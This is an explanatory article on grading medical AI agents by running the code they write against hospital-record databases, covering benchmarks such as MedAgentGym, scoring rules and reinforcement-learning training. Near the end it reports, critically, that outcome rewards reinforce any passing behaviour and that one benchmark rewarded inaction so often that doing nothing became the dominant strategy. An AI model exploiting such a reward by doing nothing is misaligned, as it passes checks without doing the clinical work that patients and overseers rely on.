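# Running model-written code as a correctness check for medical AI agents

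## What does it mean to grade a medical agent by running its code?

Execution-based grading scores a program written by a language model by running it and comparing the result with a stored answer. The grader that makes the comparison is usually a short program itself, and the wording of the model's program doesn't affect the score. Medical researchers use this method on AI systems that answer questions about patients by querying hospital databases, computing clinical scores or placing orders in a simulated hospital. They can also use the comparison to train such a system by rewarding only the attempts that match.

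A small invented case has all the parts. A doctor wants the highest potassium result on file for patient 107, because too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm. The laboratory table looks like this:

| patient | test | value (mmol/L) | time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | potassium | 4.1 | 3 March, 06:10 |
| 107 | sodium | 139 | 3 March, 06:10 |
| 107 | potassium | 5.8 | 3 March, 14:30 |
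| 107 | potassium | 5.2 | 4 March, 06:05 |
| 212 | potassium | 6.3 | 3 March, 09:00 |

A language model gets the question along with a description of the table, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying database tables:

```
SELECT MAX(value)
FROM labs
WHERE patient = 107 AND test = 'potassium';
```

The query selects the rows for patient 107, excludes the sodium row and returns the largest remaining value, 5.8. The people who built the evaluation had already run their own query and stored its result as the reference answer. That result was also 5.8, so the model passes. If the model had left out the condition on the patient, the query would have returned 6.3, which is another patient's value. If it had left out the condition on the lab test, the query would have returned 139, a sodium value. Both faulty queries run without an error message, and only the comparison with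 the reference answer exposes them.

### Records, databases and agents

An electronic health record (EHR) is the database in which a hospital stores its patients' diagnoses, test results, drugs and notes. Real EHRs are far messier than the table above. One table may list a potassium result under a code number, a second may define the code, and a third may link the patient to a particular hospital stay, so even a simple question can require three tables.

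Researchers mostly use public databases that leave out patients' identities, most often MIMIC. Its current version, MIMIC-IV, comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). Its tables share identification numbers for patients and admissions (*Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*), so a query can follow one person from table to table. The full MIMIC-IV database has 365,000 patients, 31 tables and more than 500 million records, according to *EHR-Complex*, a test for medical agents (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also often use MIMIC-III, the version before MIMIC-IV, and eICU, which pools intensive-care records from many hospitals.

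SQL works on tables, but hospital systems increasingly exchange data using FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and web interface for reading and writing health records. FHIR breaks a record into small nested documents, or "resources", that refer to one another. A program fetches them with a short request that names the resource type, the patient, a code for the test and perhaps a date. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests question answering over FHIR on data in which the average patient has about 9,000 resources.

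An agent is a language model that acts in several steps. It writes code, runs it, reads the result or error message, and decides what to do next. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of messages, code and results on one task. For the potassium question, a trajectory might begin with a query that lists all the test names, continue with one that fails because of a misspelled column, and end with the query above. On EHR-Complex, an agent may take up to 50 turns before it has to answer.

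### The match rule

Write $y$ for the agent's final answer and $y^*$ for the reference answer. The grading rule is then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Qiao and colleagues define success on EHR-Complex in exactly this way, and *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a large collection of medical coding tasks. Only the final answer counts, so earlier steps neither earn nor lose credit. An agent that finds the right table, the right patient and the right test but wrongly reports 5.2 gets the same zero as an agent whose program crashed.

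Graders compare outputs because a question seldom has just one correct program. An agent could sort patient 107's potassium results from high to low and take the top row, or load the table into Python and loop over it. Both programs return 5.8, but neither looks much like the stored query, so comparing text could wrongly reject them. It could also accept an incorrect query. Deleting `patient = 107 AND` from the query above barely changes the text, but the query then returns another patient's result.

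Agents often reply in sentences, which makes their outputs harder to compare. A simple equality test would reject "the peak was 5.8 on Tuesday" even if 5.8 is the right number. Lee and colleagues therefore had another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compare the outputs. They reviewed 500 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 97% of them. That is a good rate, but a small share of passes and fails on such a test still comes from the grader's mistakes.

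### Where the method came from

Grading model-written code by running it began outside medicine. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to turn questions about Wikipedia tables into SQL, and scored each query by running it. A query earned +1 for a correct result, −1 if it was valid but gave a wrong result, and −2 if it would not run. They used execution because training on the exact text penalizes a model for putting a query's conditions ("over 18", "male") in a different order, even though the order doesn't change the result. The reward from execution modestly raised the share of correct results, from 57.1% to 59.4%. They also pointed out that a query that doesn't match the question can still return the right result.

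Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for grading programs in general by running them. They wrote 164 small programming problems, each with unit tests that give a function some input and compare its output with the expected one. They also scored the programs by BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text. The BLEU scores of right and wrong programs overlapped so much that a higher score did not reliably mean a better program.

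MIMICSQL (2020) was the first dataset to pair questions about hospital records with SQL queries. Wang and colleagues generated its questions automatically from fixed rules. Many newer tests take their questions from EHRSQL, for which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) polled the staff of Konyang University Hospital in South Korea about what they look up in the records. The 222 respondents, including physicians, nurses and insurance reviewers, contributed 1,742 questions. Some were simple lookups, such as the time of a patient's first prescription, while others required computation, such as finding the five diagnoses with the lowest four-year survival rate. The researchers reduced the questions to 230 templates with blanks for names, drugs and dates, 174 of them answerable from the MIMIC-III and eICU databases. Four graduate students then spent five months writing the matching SQL for both databases.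 Filling in the blanks produced about 24,000 pairs of questions and queries. A model got credit for an answer only if its query returned the correct result.

The databases used in EHRSQL differ from the hospitals' own. The researchers moved all admissions into the years 2100 to 2105, shuffled values among patients for extra privacy, and added a table of randomly drawn hospital costs. A reference answer about a patient's bill is therefore correct only for the altered database. These changes don't harm a test of query writing, but they limit what we can learn about medicine from the answers.

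In EHRSQL, a model wrote one query and was finished. In *EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote Python, a separate program ran it, and the result or error went back to GPT-4 for up to ten rounds. In an example from the workshop version of the paper, the agent looked for the most expensive hospital stay that involved a certain diagnosis. Its first program searched the cost table by diagnosis code and failed because that table has no such column. After receiving the error message, the agent rewrote the program to look up the admission numbers for the diagnosis, then the costs for those admissions. To get reference answers, the researchers ran stored SQL commands and discarded those that failed or returned nothing.

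EHRAgent answered 58.97% of the MIMIC-III questions correctly, but only 24.55% when the researchers made it plan in ordinary language instead of code. Both results are dated because they came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, but the match rule is still used with newer models and questions. On EHR-Complex, whose reference queries have nearly three times as many structural parts as those in EHRSQL, the best of the twelve models that Qiao and colleagues tested reached 62.3%. Most of the difficulty lay in questions about groups of patients. Kimi-K2.5, one of the two leading models, averaged 0.85 on questions about a single patient and 0.40 on questions about many. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78.3% for GPT-5.4 on a newer set of questions built on the same database, counting only the questions that the records can answer.

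### Why have the agent write code at all?

Hospital staff get their routine information from fixed screens and reports. Shi and colleagues note that staff often need a data engineer for anything else. An agent that takes questions in plain English could save them the wait. Such an agent may not need to write code, since it could read the record and answer directly.

One obstacle is that the average full record in the FHIR tests was about 3 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), more than the models tested could take in at once. The other is that language models have been surprisingly bad at counting rows, even in very small tables.

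The clearest evidence on counting comes from *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026), which used records from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The researchers randomly sampled 50,000 of 407,080 emergency-department visits from 2024 and built 50 tables at each of 25 sizes, ranging from 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. They gave nine models two tasks. The counting task was to say how many rows met one condition, and the filtering task was to apply several conditions at once, including at least one exclusion. Some prompts asked for the answer directly, and others asked the model to reason step by step first. For the filtering task only, the researchers also had each model write Python code, which they ran on the table. The study used 32,950 model calls.

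| Model | Filtering, direct answer | Filtering, step by step | Badly formatted output when writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 77.4% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.2% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.9% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 85.8% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 60.4% | not tested | 34% |

The first two columns show accuracy, which is poor for tables this small. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot, but accuracy still fell as the tables grew, with GPT-4o dropping from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest. Adding rows reduced accuracy far more than adding columns. With code, GPT-4o and both Qwen-2.5 models were nearly perfect. The smaller Qwen model's result is striking because it got barely a third of the filtering questions right when it reasoned in words. It could evidently interpret the questions and write their conditions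 in Python, but it couldn't reliably apply those conditions to 25 rows itself, which a computer does easily.

Llama-3.3-70B was the best model at filtering step by step, but the last column shows that 98% of its code attempts were not in the format the researchers' software required. A grader that runs code scores such an attempt as a failure, regardless of what the model understood. A low score under execution-based grading can therefore reflect formatting errors as well as errors in medicine or logic.

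The code result is based on only 50 tables per model, and even 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 93%. The set-up was also simpler than an agent's usual work, because the models had no database to explore and no chance to correct an error. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their accuracy shouldn't be taken to represent what current models can do. The gap between working through rows in words and running a program over them is the more durable finding, and it fits the FHIR results. When Lee and colleagues let an agent built on o4-mini run Python on the resources it had fetched, its share of correct answers rose from 20% to 50%. The share of relevant resources it found hardly changed (71% without code, 68% with it), so the gain came from how the agent used the data.

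A prebuilt tool is sometimes better than newly written code. Many clinical calculations, such as risk scores, follow a fixed published formula that a programmer can build into a tool and check once. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which calculators made for the task cut the wrong answers of GPT-based agents from 64% to 4.8%. The calculators worked better than letting the agents write and run their own code. Writing code is useful when no one has already built the right tool, which is normal when a doctor has an unexpected question about a patient.

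### Five claims behind one pass

Passing a test does not by itself show that an agent can do the job. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) surveys recent tests of EHR agents and finds that they focus on correct answers, successful execution and the completion of predefined tasks, but a hospital would want to know more. A pass could be evidence for at least five different claims, which need different kinds of support.

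1. The program ran. This is the weakest claim, and it says little about the answer. EHRAgent produced a program that ran for 85.86% of the MIMIC-III questions and a correct answer for 58.97%, so on roughly 27 questions in every 100 it delivered a wrong result with no error message. One agent in the FHIR tests had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach drug. Its code looked for the drug's name inside each prescription, but in this record the prescriptions pointed to separate resources that held the names. The program ran smoothly and returned 0. The correct count was 1. Shi and colleagues themselves warn against reading much into the rate of completed programs, since in a clinic an admitted failure is generally safer than a wrong answer.

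2. The output matched the reference answer. The match rule tests this claim directly, and where the answer is a single number or date there is little room for dispute. It is a claim about two stored values being equal, on one database, on one occasion.

3. The reference answer is right. Somebody wrote the query behind it. The students who labelled EHRSQL had to make many assumptions along the way, for instance about which column records a given medical event and when to count duplicates only once. Suppose that patient 107's hospital files potassium results from its blood-gas machines under a second test name, and that one of those results was 6.0. A reference query that overlooks the second name gives 5.8. An agent with the same blind spot passes, and a more careful agent fails.

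4. The method would work for other patients. A query that returned patient 107's first potassium result above 5.5 would also give 5.8, and it would be wrong for anyone whose potassium went on rising afterwards. Chen and colleagues ran each function through 7.7 tests on average, which gives a faulty program several chances to slip. A question about a hospital database usually comes with one database and one stored answer.

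5. The clinical judgement is sound. Red blood cells that burst in the sample tube release potassium, so a reading of 5.8 may say more about how a nurse drew the blood than about the patient. A doctor would look at the repeat test the next morning, the heart tracing, the kidneys and the drug list before deciding whether to treat. The potassium question asked for none of this, and an agent can score 1 on it without any idea of what a high potassium means.

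## How is a grading environment built, and what does it count as correct?

The potassium question needed one table, one query and one stored number. To test or train an agent, researchers need thousands of such questions, a safe place to run the agent's code, and a grading rule that suits each kind of task. MedAgentGym, mentioned earlier for its match rule, combines all three. Xu and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, with 72,413 tasks in 129 categories from 12 biomedical datasets. A 2025 version of their paper gives the same number of tasks but covers "over 25" language models, while the accepted version covers 29.

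The tasks are less varied than 129 categories might suggest. About 75% are questions about hospital databases, mostly MIMIC-III, and another 15% are clinical calculations. The remaining 10% includes bioinformatics programs, statistical analyses, comparisons of doctors' notes with database tables, work in a simulated hospital system, and only 18 tasks that require building a prediction model. Xu and colleagues also made 1,200 questions about sample sizes for clinical trials by changing one value in each original question a hundred times, which implies only about a dozen originals.

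### What happens during a session

Each task runs in a Docker container, a closed-off software environment with its own files and programs. If the agent's code deletes a table, the damage stays inside the container. The containers also help keep patient records private, which is needed because the licence for MIMIC and eICU forbids passing records to outside services. The licence also limited the choice of models. The only commercial models in the 2025 tests were OpenAI's, which the researchers could use through a Microsoft service after opting out of human review of their data.

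The agent starts with the question and a description of the data. For MIMIC-III, the description lists 17 tables with their columns and explains how identification numbers link them. The agent can then take four kinds of action:

- request information, for instance from a patient's records
- use a terminal to install software or manage files
- run code that it has written
- debug, which means getting a plain-language explanation of an error

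Xu and colleagues counted these actions in successful attempts by GPT-4.1 mini. On MIMIC-III questions, 71% of the actions requested information and 29% ran code. On calculation tasks, which have no database to explore, 75% ran code and 25% were for debugging.

When a program crashes, GPT-4.1 mini explains the error message and the agent can try again. In one bioinformatics task, the agent tried to call a function on a graph object that didn't have it, then corrected the call after getting the explanation. Switching debugging off lowered performance on all tasks. But the agent gets an error message only when a program crashes, so it would get no warning if its potassium query returned another patient's value.

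The researchers also gave a GPT-4 agent ready-made functions for loading tables, filtering rows and calculating dates, but the agent did worse on MIMIC-III questions with them than without them. In the experiment described earlier, purpose-built calculators had helped agents with risk scores. The results probably differ because a risk score has one fixed formula, while questions about a database vary too much for a small set of functions to fit them all.

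An agent has 15 turns and 120 seconds of running time per session, and it can take in at most 32,768 tokens. If it runs out of turns, it scores zero, just as it would for a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini's successful attempts averaged 9.25 turns, so the 15-turn limit leaves some room, but not much. Among other environments, EHR-Complex allows 50 turns, and *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows 100 for agents that operate a simulated EHR through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

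### A database question

For each EHRSQL question, Xu and colleagues ran its SQL query and stored the result as the reference answer. They dropped questions whose queries returned nothing, so an agent can't earn credit here by reporting that the records hold no answer. According to the MedAgentGym documentation, the task file contains an identifier, the question and the answer. The developers left out the reference code to encourage agents to find their own solutions.

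The agent gets the tables as files and works mainly in Python. Its output must match the reference answer exactly. This is harder for lists than for single numbers or dates, because two correct programs may return the same drugs in a different order.

A grader could avoid this problem by comparing the answers as sets, which have no order or duplicates. This would work well for checking which drugs a patient received. But if the answer must rank the drugs by cost, a backwards ranking would also pass.

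However the grader compares answers, it doesn't check how the agent reached them. The agent may have searched only part of the record, as happened in one MedUIGym task about a patient's contraceptive history. Qiao and colleagues ran the task once with direct database queries and once through the screen. The direct query returned implant records going back to 2012. The screen-based agent left a 2018–2020 date filter on during one of its searches, later cleared it, and never repeated the search. The two attempts retrieved different records but earned the same score. Agents can also answer some benchmark questions from memory or common patterns without opening the data files, a problem that *DSGym*, an environment for data-science agents in general, addresses.

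### A clinical calculation

The calculation tasks come from MedCalc-Bench, a dataset of patient notes, each paired with a question that names a calculation. Xu and colleagues removed the worked solutions, so the agent has to find the relevant facts in the note, recall the formula and write a program that prints only the result.

Suppose the question asks for creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function that doctors use to set drug doses. For a man, the Cockcroft–Gault formula is

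$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}$$

with weight in kilograms and blood creatinine in mg/dL. A 60-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 comes out at 70.71 mL/min.

Whether the grader accepts an answer of 70.7 depends on its tolerance. MedCalc-Bench itself accepts numeric results within 5% of the reference answer, which here means 67.17 to 74.25. Xu and colleagues specify an exact match and mention no tolerance, so their rule, taken literally, rejects 70.7 for harmless rounding. The 5% rule accepts 70.7, but it also accepts 68.06, the result for an agent that misread the patient's age as 63. The exact rule probably didn't lower scores much, since GPT-4.1 still passed 86% of these tasks, but scores under the two rules aren't directly comparable.

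Under either rule, the agent doesn't have to decide whether the formula suits the patient, because the question specifies which one to use. A pass also shows that the agent's answer is correct only if the reference answer is right, and some reference answers in MedCalc-Bench are wrong.

### A bioinformatics function

In BioCoder, the agent must write working functions based on real bioinformatics software. The task with the graph object, for example, was to write a function that adds exchange reactions to a network of biochemical reactions. The grader runs the agent's function on test cases and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

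BioCoder came with test cases for its test tasks but not for its training tasks. Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini use the reference functions to write the missing test cases and the surrounding code that each function needs. They kept only the material that ran without errors.

This filter removes broken tests, but it can't show whether the remaining tests cover difficult inputs or whether the reference function does what the task description asks. If the reference function mishandles an empty list, a test that includes an empty list will expect the wrong output. An agent that handles the list properly then fails, and if the test serves as a training reward, the agent learns to copy the mistake. A pass shows only that the agent's function behaves like the reference function on the inputs tested, not that it does so on other inputs or that the code is readable or fast.

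### An order for a patient

MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's FHIR system, where an agent can look up results and place orders. Xu and colleagues ran the supplied solutions on the simulated server to get reference answers. The agent must report the values it looked up and the content of any request to change the record.

*MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task in detail. The agent had to find a patient's latest potassium result from the past 24 hours. If it was above 5.5 mmol/L, the agent had to order an immediate heart tracing and a repeat blood test in two hours. The grader ran 11 checks. In one attempt, the agent ignored the 24-hour limit, placed neither order and passed 2 of the 11.

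A strict pass/fail rule gives that attempt a zero. Wang and colleagues also calculate a process score with partial credit:

$$\mu = r + (1 - r)\,\frac{c}{2}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the task is solved and 0 if not, and $c$ is the share of checks passed. The attempt above scores half of 2/11, or about 0.09. An attempt that doesn't solve the task can earn at most half a point. The agent later wrote itself a procedure based on its failures and passed all 11 checks.

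These checks cover what the agent ordered and when, not just whether one number matches. But the task supplied the threshold of 5.5 and the two orders to place, so an agent can pass by following the instruction, without working out for itself what to do about a potassium of 5.8.

### A prediction model

In the EHRSHOT tasks, the agent gets prepared data and trains a statistical model to predict something about patients' health. It then saves a file with one predicted label per patient. The grader calculates accuracy, the share of correct labels among patients held out for testing. There is no pass mark, so a task's score can be anything from 0 to 100%.

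The instructions require machine learning and warn that scores from random guessing will not count. Accuracy alone can't enforce this, because the file of predictions looks the same whether they were learned or guessed. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. If 90 of 100 patients survive, a program that predicts survival for everyone scores 90% and identifies none of the patients who die.

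MedUIGym includes a similar task, predicting deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, but two of its scores are weak evidence of how well the models understood the patients. GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest accuracy of any model tested on the full set, 89.2%, at a setting where it answered only 5.5% of the TREQS database questions. Most intensive-care patients survive, so it could have reached a high score by nearly always predicting survival. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 7.8% at its highest effort setting, far worse than tossing a coin. Attempts that end in a tool error score zero on MedUIGym, which may partly explain this score.

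### Scores by type of task

The 2025 version of the MedAgentGym paper has a table of scores on eight datasets for models released up to May 2025. The table also compares three of the models with human engineers, who tried a small random sample of the tasks.

| Dataset and type of task | Test tasks | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Qwen3-32B | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, database questions | 581 | 69% | 76% | 52% | 8 of 10 |
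| eICU, database questions | 610 | 65% | 70% | 61% | 5 of 8 |
| TREQS, database questions | 995 | 75% | 74% | 54% | 7 of 10 |
| MedCalc-Bench, calculations | 1,046 | 86% | 78% | 64% | 5 of 7 |
| MedAgentBench, simulated hospital | 59 | 58% | 59% | 46% | 6 of 6 |
| BioCoder, functions | 156 | 53% | 43% | 33% | 2 of 8 |
| BioDSBench, data analysis | 49 | 67% | 73% | 29% | 0 of 3 |
| EHRSHOT, prediction (accuracy) | 15 | 88% | 50% | 47% | 89% |

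Xu and colleagues conclude that models do better on structured tasks, such as queries and calculations, than on open-ended ones. That is true of most models, although GPT-4.1 had its best result in prediction. GPT-4.1 also had the highest overall score, 70.15%, ahead of o4-mini at 65.67%.

That ranking depends on the averaging method, which gives every dataset equal weight, so the 15 prediction tasks count as much as the 1,046 calculations. Without the prediction tasks, o4-mini leads GPT-4.1 by 67.9% to 67.6%. For a hospital that wants an agent to answer database questions, the first three rows are more useful than the overall score.

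Medical training helped little with this kind of work and sometimes hurt performance. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training in clinical reasoning, answered 5% of the MIMIC-III questions correctly, compared with 13% for Qwen2.5-7B. It did better than Qwen2.5-7B on calculations (38% versus 26%), presumably because those depend more on knowing medical formulas. Models trained for coding weren't reliably better either.

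### How did human engineers do?

The engineers were PhD candidates with more than six years of experience in areas such as biomedical engineering and database querying. They attempted 83 tasks from all 12 datasets. They got 39 of the 52 structured tasks right (75%), taking 7.6 minutes per task on average. Open-ended tasks took them 34 minutes each. Xu and colleagues report a 45% success rate on the open-ended tasks, but that figure combines passes with prediction accuracy. The engineers passed 9 of the 23 open-ended tasks that were graded pass or fail.

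The engineers' most surprising result was on EHRCon, which involves comparing a doctor's notes with the database to find inconsistencies. They solved 1 of 6 tasks, spending 40 minutes on each, while GPT-4.1 scored 63% on a larger sample. This is weak evidence that the model is better at the job, because one success in six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The reference answer includes the number of inconsistencies, so missing one in a long note is probably enough to fail. Xu and colleagues don't report why the engineers failed, and the engineers may have disagreed with the reference answers about what counts as an inconsistency.

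The engineers' 75% on structured tasks is also hard to interpret. Skilled people may make mistakes on a quarter of such tasks, or some of the questions may be ambiguous or have faulty reference answers. The sample is too small to tell, and no clinicians took part. The paper also reports that o4-mini got 100% on 500 questions from EHR-SeqSQL, another set of database questions, while GPT-4.1 got 78% and the engineers got 8 of 10. The perfect score is suspicious and may be a mistake, because o4-mini would have had to match every reference answer, including any wrong ones.

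### Why did the best model fail?

Xu and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-4.1, the strongest model in their 2025 tests. They found that 50.39% were loops, in which the agent kept repeating the same action in its final turns, probably because it had got stuck without reaching an answer.

Because the share of loops is high, an agent could pass more tasks without knowing any more medicine, by learning to notice when it is repeating itself and try something else.

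### Newer models and other grading rules

In November 2026, Qiao and colleagues published MedUIGym results for newer models than those above, using some of the same datasets. GPT-6.1 Terra answered 76% of the MIMIC-III questions, 85% of the eICU questions and 74% of the TREQS questions, but because of its cost, they tested it on only about 40 questions from each dataset. No model given the full test scored above 65% on any of the three datasets.

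These scores are little or no better than o4-mini's, but the tasks are not equivalent. Agents in MedUIGym have to find everything on a screen. When Qiao and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash direct access to the same records, its average on the main group of datasets rose from 44.7% to 64.7%, and its score on EHR-Complex questions rose from 5.9% to 64.7%. On MedAgentBench, the model did better using the screen, scoring 80.0% against 53.3% with direct access. The model, records and grading criteria were the same in each comparison, so the interface alone can change a score by 20 percentage points or more.

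In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 89.0% on EHR-SeqSQL questions from MedAgentGym, which agents answer by querying a database in code. Their agent was a small, 9-billion-parameter model trained on tasks of this kind. They used their own split of training and test questions, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 2025 scores.

Pass rates also depend on how much an agent has to get right to pass a task. GPT-6.1 Terra passed every sampled task from MedAgentBench, including ones such as retrieving a patient's latest magnesium result. It passed only 10% of the sampled tasks from PhysicianBench, where every part of a longer workflow must succeed. To pass one of these, the agent has to assess the kidney function of a patient with a drug-resistant urinary infection, choose an antibiotic, and document its safety before the patient receives chemotherapy.

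The scores so far also come mostly from a single attempt at each task, so they don't show how consistent an agent is. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k, the share that it solves in all k. Qiao and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash attempt each of 261 tasks 16 times. It solved an average of 45.4% of the tasks with one attempt, 78.8% at least once, but only 11.3% every time.

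## How does a pass or fail train a model, and how far do the gains carry?

GLM-5.3-Flash solved most of its 261 tasks at least once in 16 attempts, but few of them every time. Researchers can train a model on mixed results like these. The grader has already separated the passing attempts from the failing ones, so nobody has to read them. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token, so that the model writes more of what passed or less of what failed.

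### Copying the attempts that passed

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example text. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts the training tasks, and the researchers keep only the trajectories that pass. They then adjust the student model's weights to make each token the teacher wrote more probable, given the text before it. In the potassium example, the student would become more likely to follow the question with `SELECT MAX(value)`, then the condition on the patient, and so on. The database's replies stay in the trajectory as context, but the student isn't trained to produce them, because the database supplies them in real use.

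A student can outperform its teacher because the grader removes the teacher's failures from the training data. GPT-4.1 mini passed 84% of the MedCalc-Bench tasks in MedAgentGym, and a 7-billion-parameter student that Xu and colleagues trained on the teacher's passing trajectories passed 89%.

A trajectory can pass and still be a poor example, so Qiao and colleagues added filters when training models on EHR-RobustGym. They discarded trajectories in which the teacher ran equivalent failing code three times in a row. For 850 of their 2,000 examples, they gave the teacher a reference query and an explanation, then deleted these hints from the text. Another model checked that the remaining text still made sense, because otherwise the student might have learned to pick the right table for no visible reason.

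### Preferring passes to failures

SFT makes no use of the failed attempts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs, each with a passing text $w$ and a failing text $l$ for the same question. It minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right]\right)$$

$\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and $\pi_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the bracket. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model becomes twice as likely to write the passing text and half as likely to write the failing one, the bracket rises to 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Qiao and colleagues used,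 the loss then falls to 0.63.

Xu and colleagues paired the final program that passed with an earlier program from the same attempt that had gone wrong. In the potassium example, the pair might be the corrected query and the one with the misspelled column. Many of the failing programs presumably crashed, since an agent seldom has another reason to try again. A model trained on such pairs learns to avoid crashes, but it learns less about avoiding programs that run without error and return another patient's result.

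DPO worked best after SFT. The 7B model averaged 45% on MedAgentGym's main test tasks with DPO alone, 54% with SFT alone, and 60% with SFT followed by DPO.

### Learning from fresh attempts

The training text for SFT and DPO is usually fixed in advance. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that DPO's fixed pairs can't adapt as the model's behaviour changes. A model may stop making the mistakes in its pairs and start making new ones. In online reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks during training, the grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's weights before the next round. The score is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result.

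A raw score of 1 or 0 does not reflect how hard the task is for the model, and passing a task it usually fails is more useful for training than passing an easy one. Online methods therefore calculate an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse an attempt did than expected. Training then makes the tokens in the attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

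Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. If the critic predicts 0.7 on an easy task, a pass has an advantage of 0.3 and a failure has one of −0.7. The critic can revise its prediction partway through a trajectory, for instance after the agent queries the wrong table. PPO also limits how far one update can move the model. In the EHR-RobustGym runs, once a token's probability had grown by 20%, a good attempt no longer pushed it higher.

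Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage depends on how it did relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose four agents' attempts at the potassium question score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the passing attempt is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The squared differences add up to 0.75. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of attempts, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are therefore

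$$\frac{0.75}{0.5} = 1.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-0.25}{0.5} = -0.5 \text{ for each failure.}$$

The update makes the successful query more likely and the three failed ones somewhat less likely.

If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, so every score equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing about the task from these attempts, even if one was a single condition away from the right query and another was nonsense. The same is true when all four pass, because every score again equals the mean.

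This is a practical problem for weak models. Before training, the 7B model passed 13% of MedAgentGym's MIMIC-III questions. If every question were equally hard for it, all four attempts would fail in 57% of groups. After SFT it passed 58%, and at that rate all four attempts would fail in only 3% of groups and all four would pass in 11%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the share of useless groups would be higher, but the calculation shows why researchers often begin with SFT. Qiao and colleagues started both PPO and GRPO from a model already trained with SFT, and had it make eight attempts per question.

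GRPO also gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. If an agent needlessly searches the sodium results before it finds the right potassium value, the update makes that search more likely too. Pan and colleagues attribute this credit-assignment problem to the outcome reward, which is zero at every step except the last. The update also reinforces any other behavior that passes. Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, found that MedAgentBench rewarded inaction so often that doing nothing was the dominant strategy.

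### Med-Copilot

Xu and colleagues used all four methods to train Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on MedAgentGym, and named the resulting models Med-Copilot. For SFT they collected 2,137 passing trajectories from GPT-4.1 mini. For DPO they used 1,646 pairs from GPT-4.1 mini and 2,939 from the agent's own attempts. The table shows their ICLR 2026 results, averaged over the eight main datasets.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | PPO | GRPO |
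|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16.89% | 53.87% | 59.90% | 57.96% | 62.17% |
| 14B | 20.12% | 63.92% | 66.37% | 69.56% | 71.42% |

The abstract of the ICLR version reports gains for the 7B model of "+43.02%" with DPO and "+45.28%" with GRPO. These are percentage points, so the model's average more than tripled. Most of the improvement came from copying the teacher through SFT, which accounts for 37 of the 43 points. DPO adds the other 6.

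The 6-point gain from DPO is less reliable than it appears. More than half of it comes from the two smallest datasets, BioDSBench and EHRSHOT, which together have 64 test tasks but make up a quarter of the average. EHRSHOT also uses the same 15 prediction tasks for training and testing, so a higher score there doesn't show that the model can handle new kinds of prediction.

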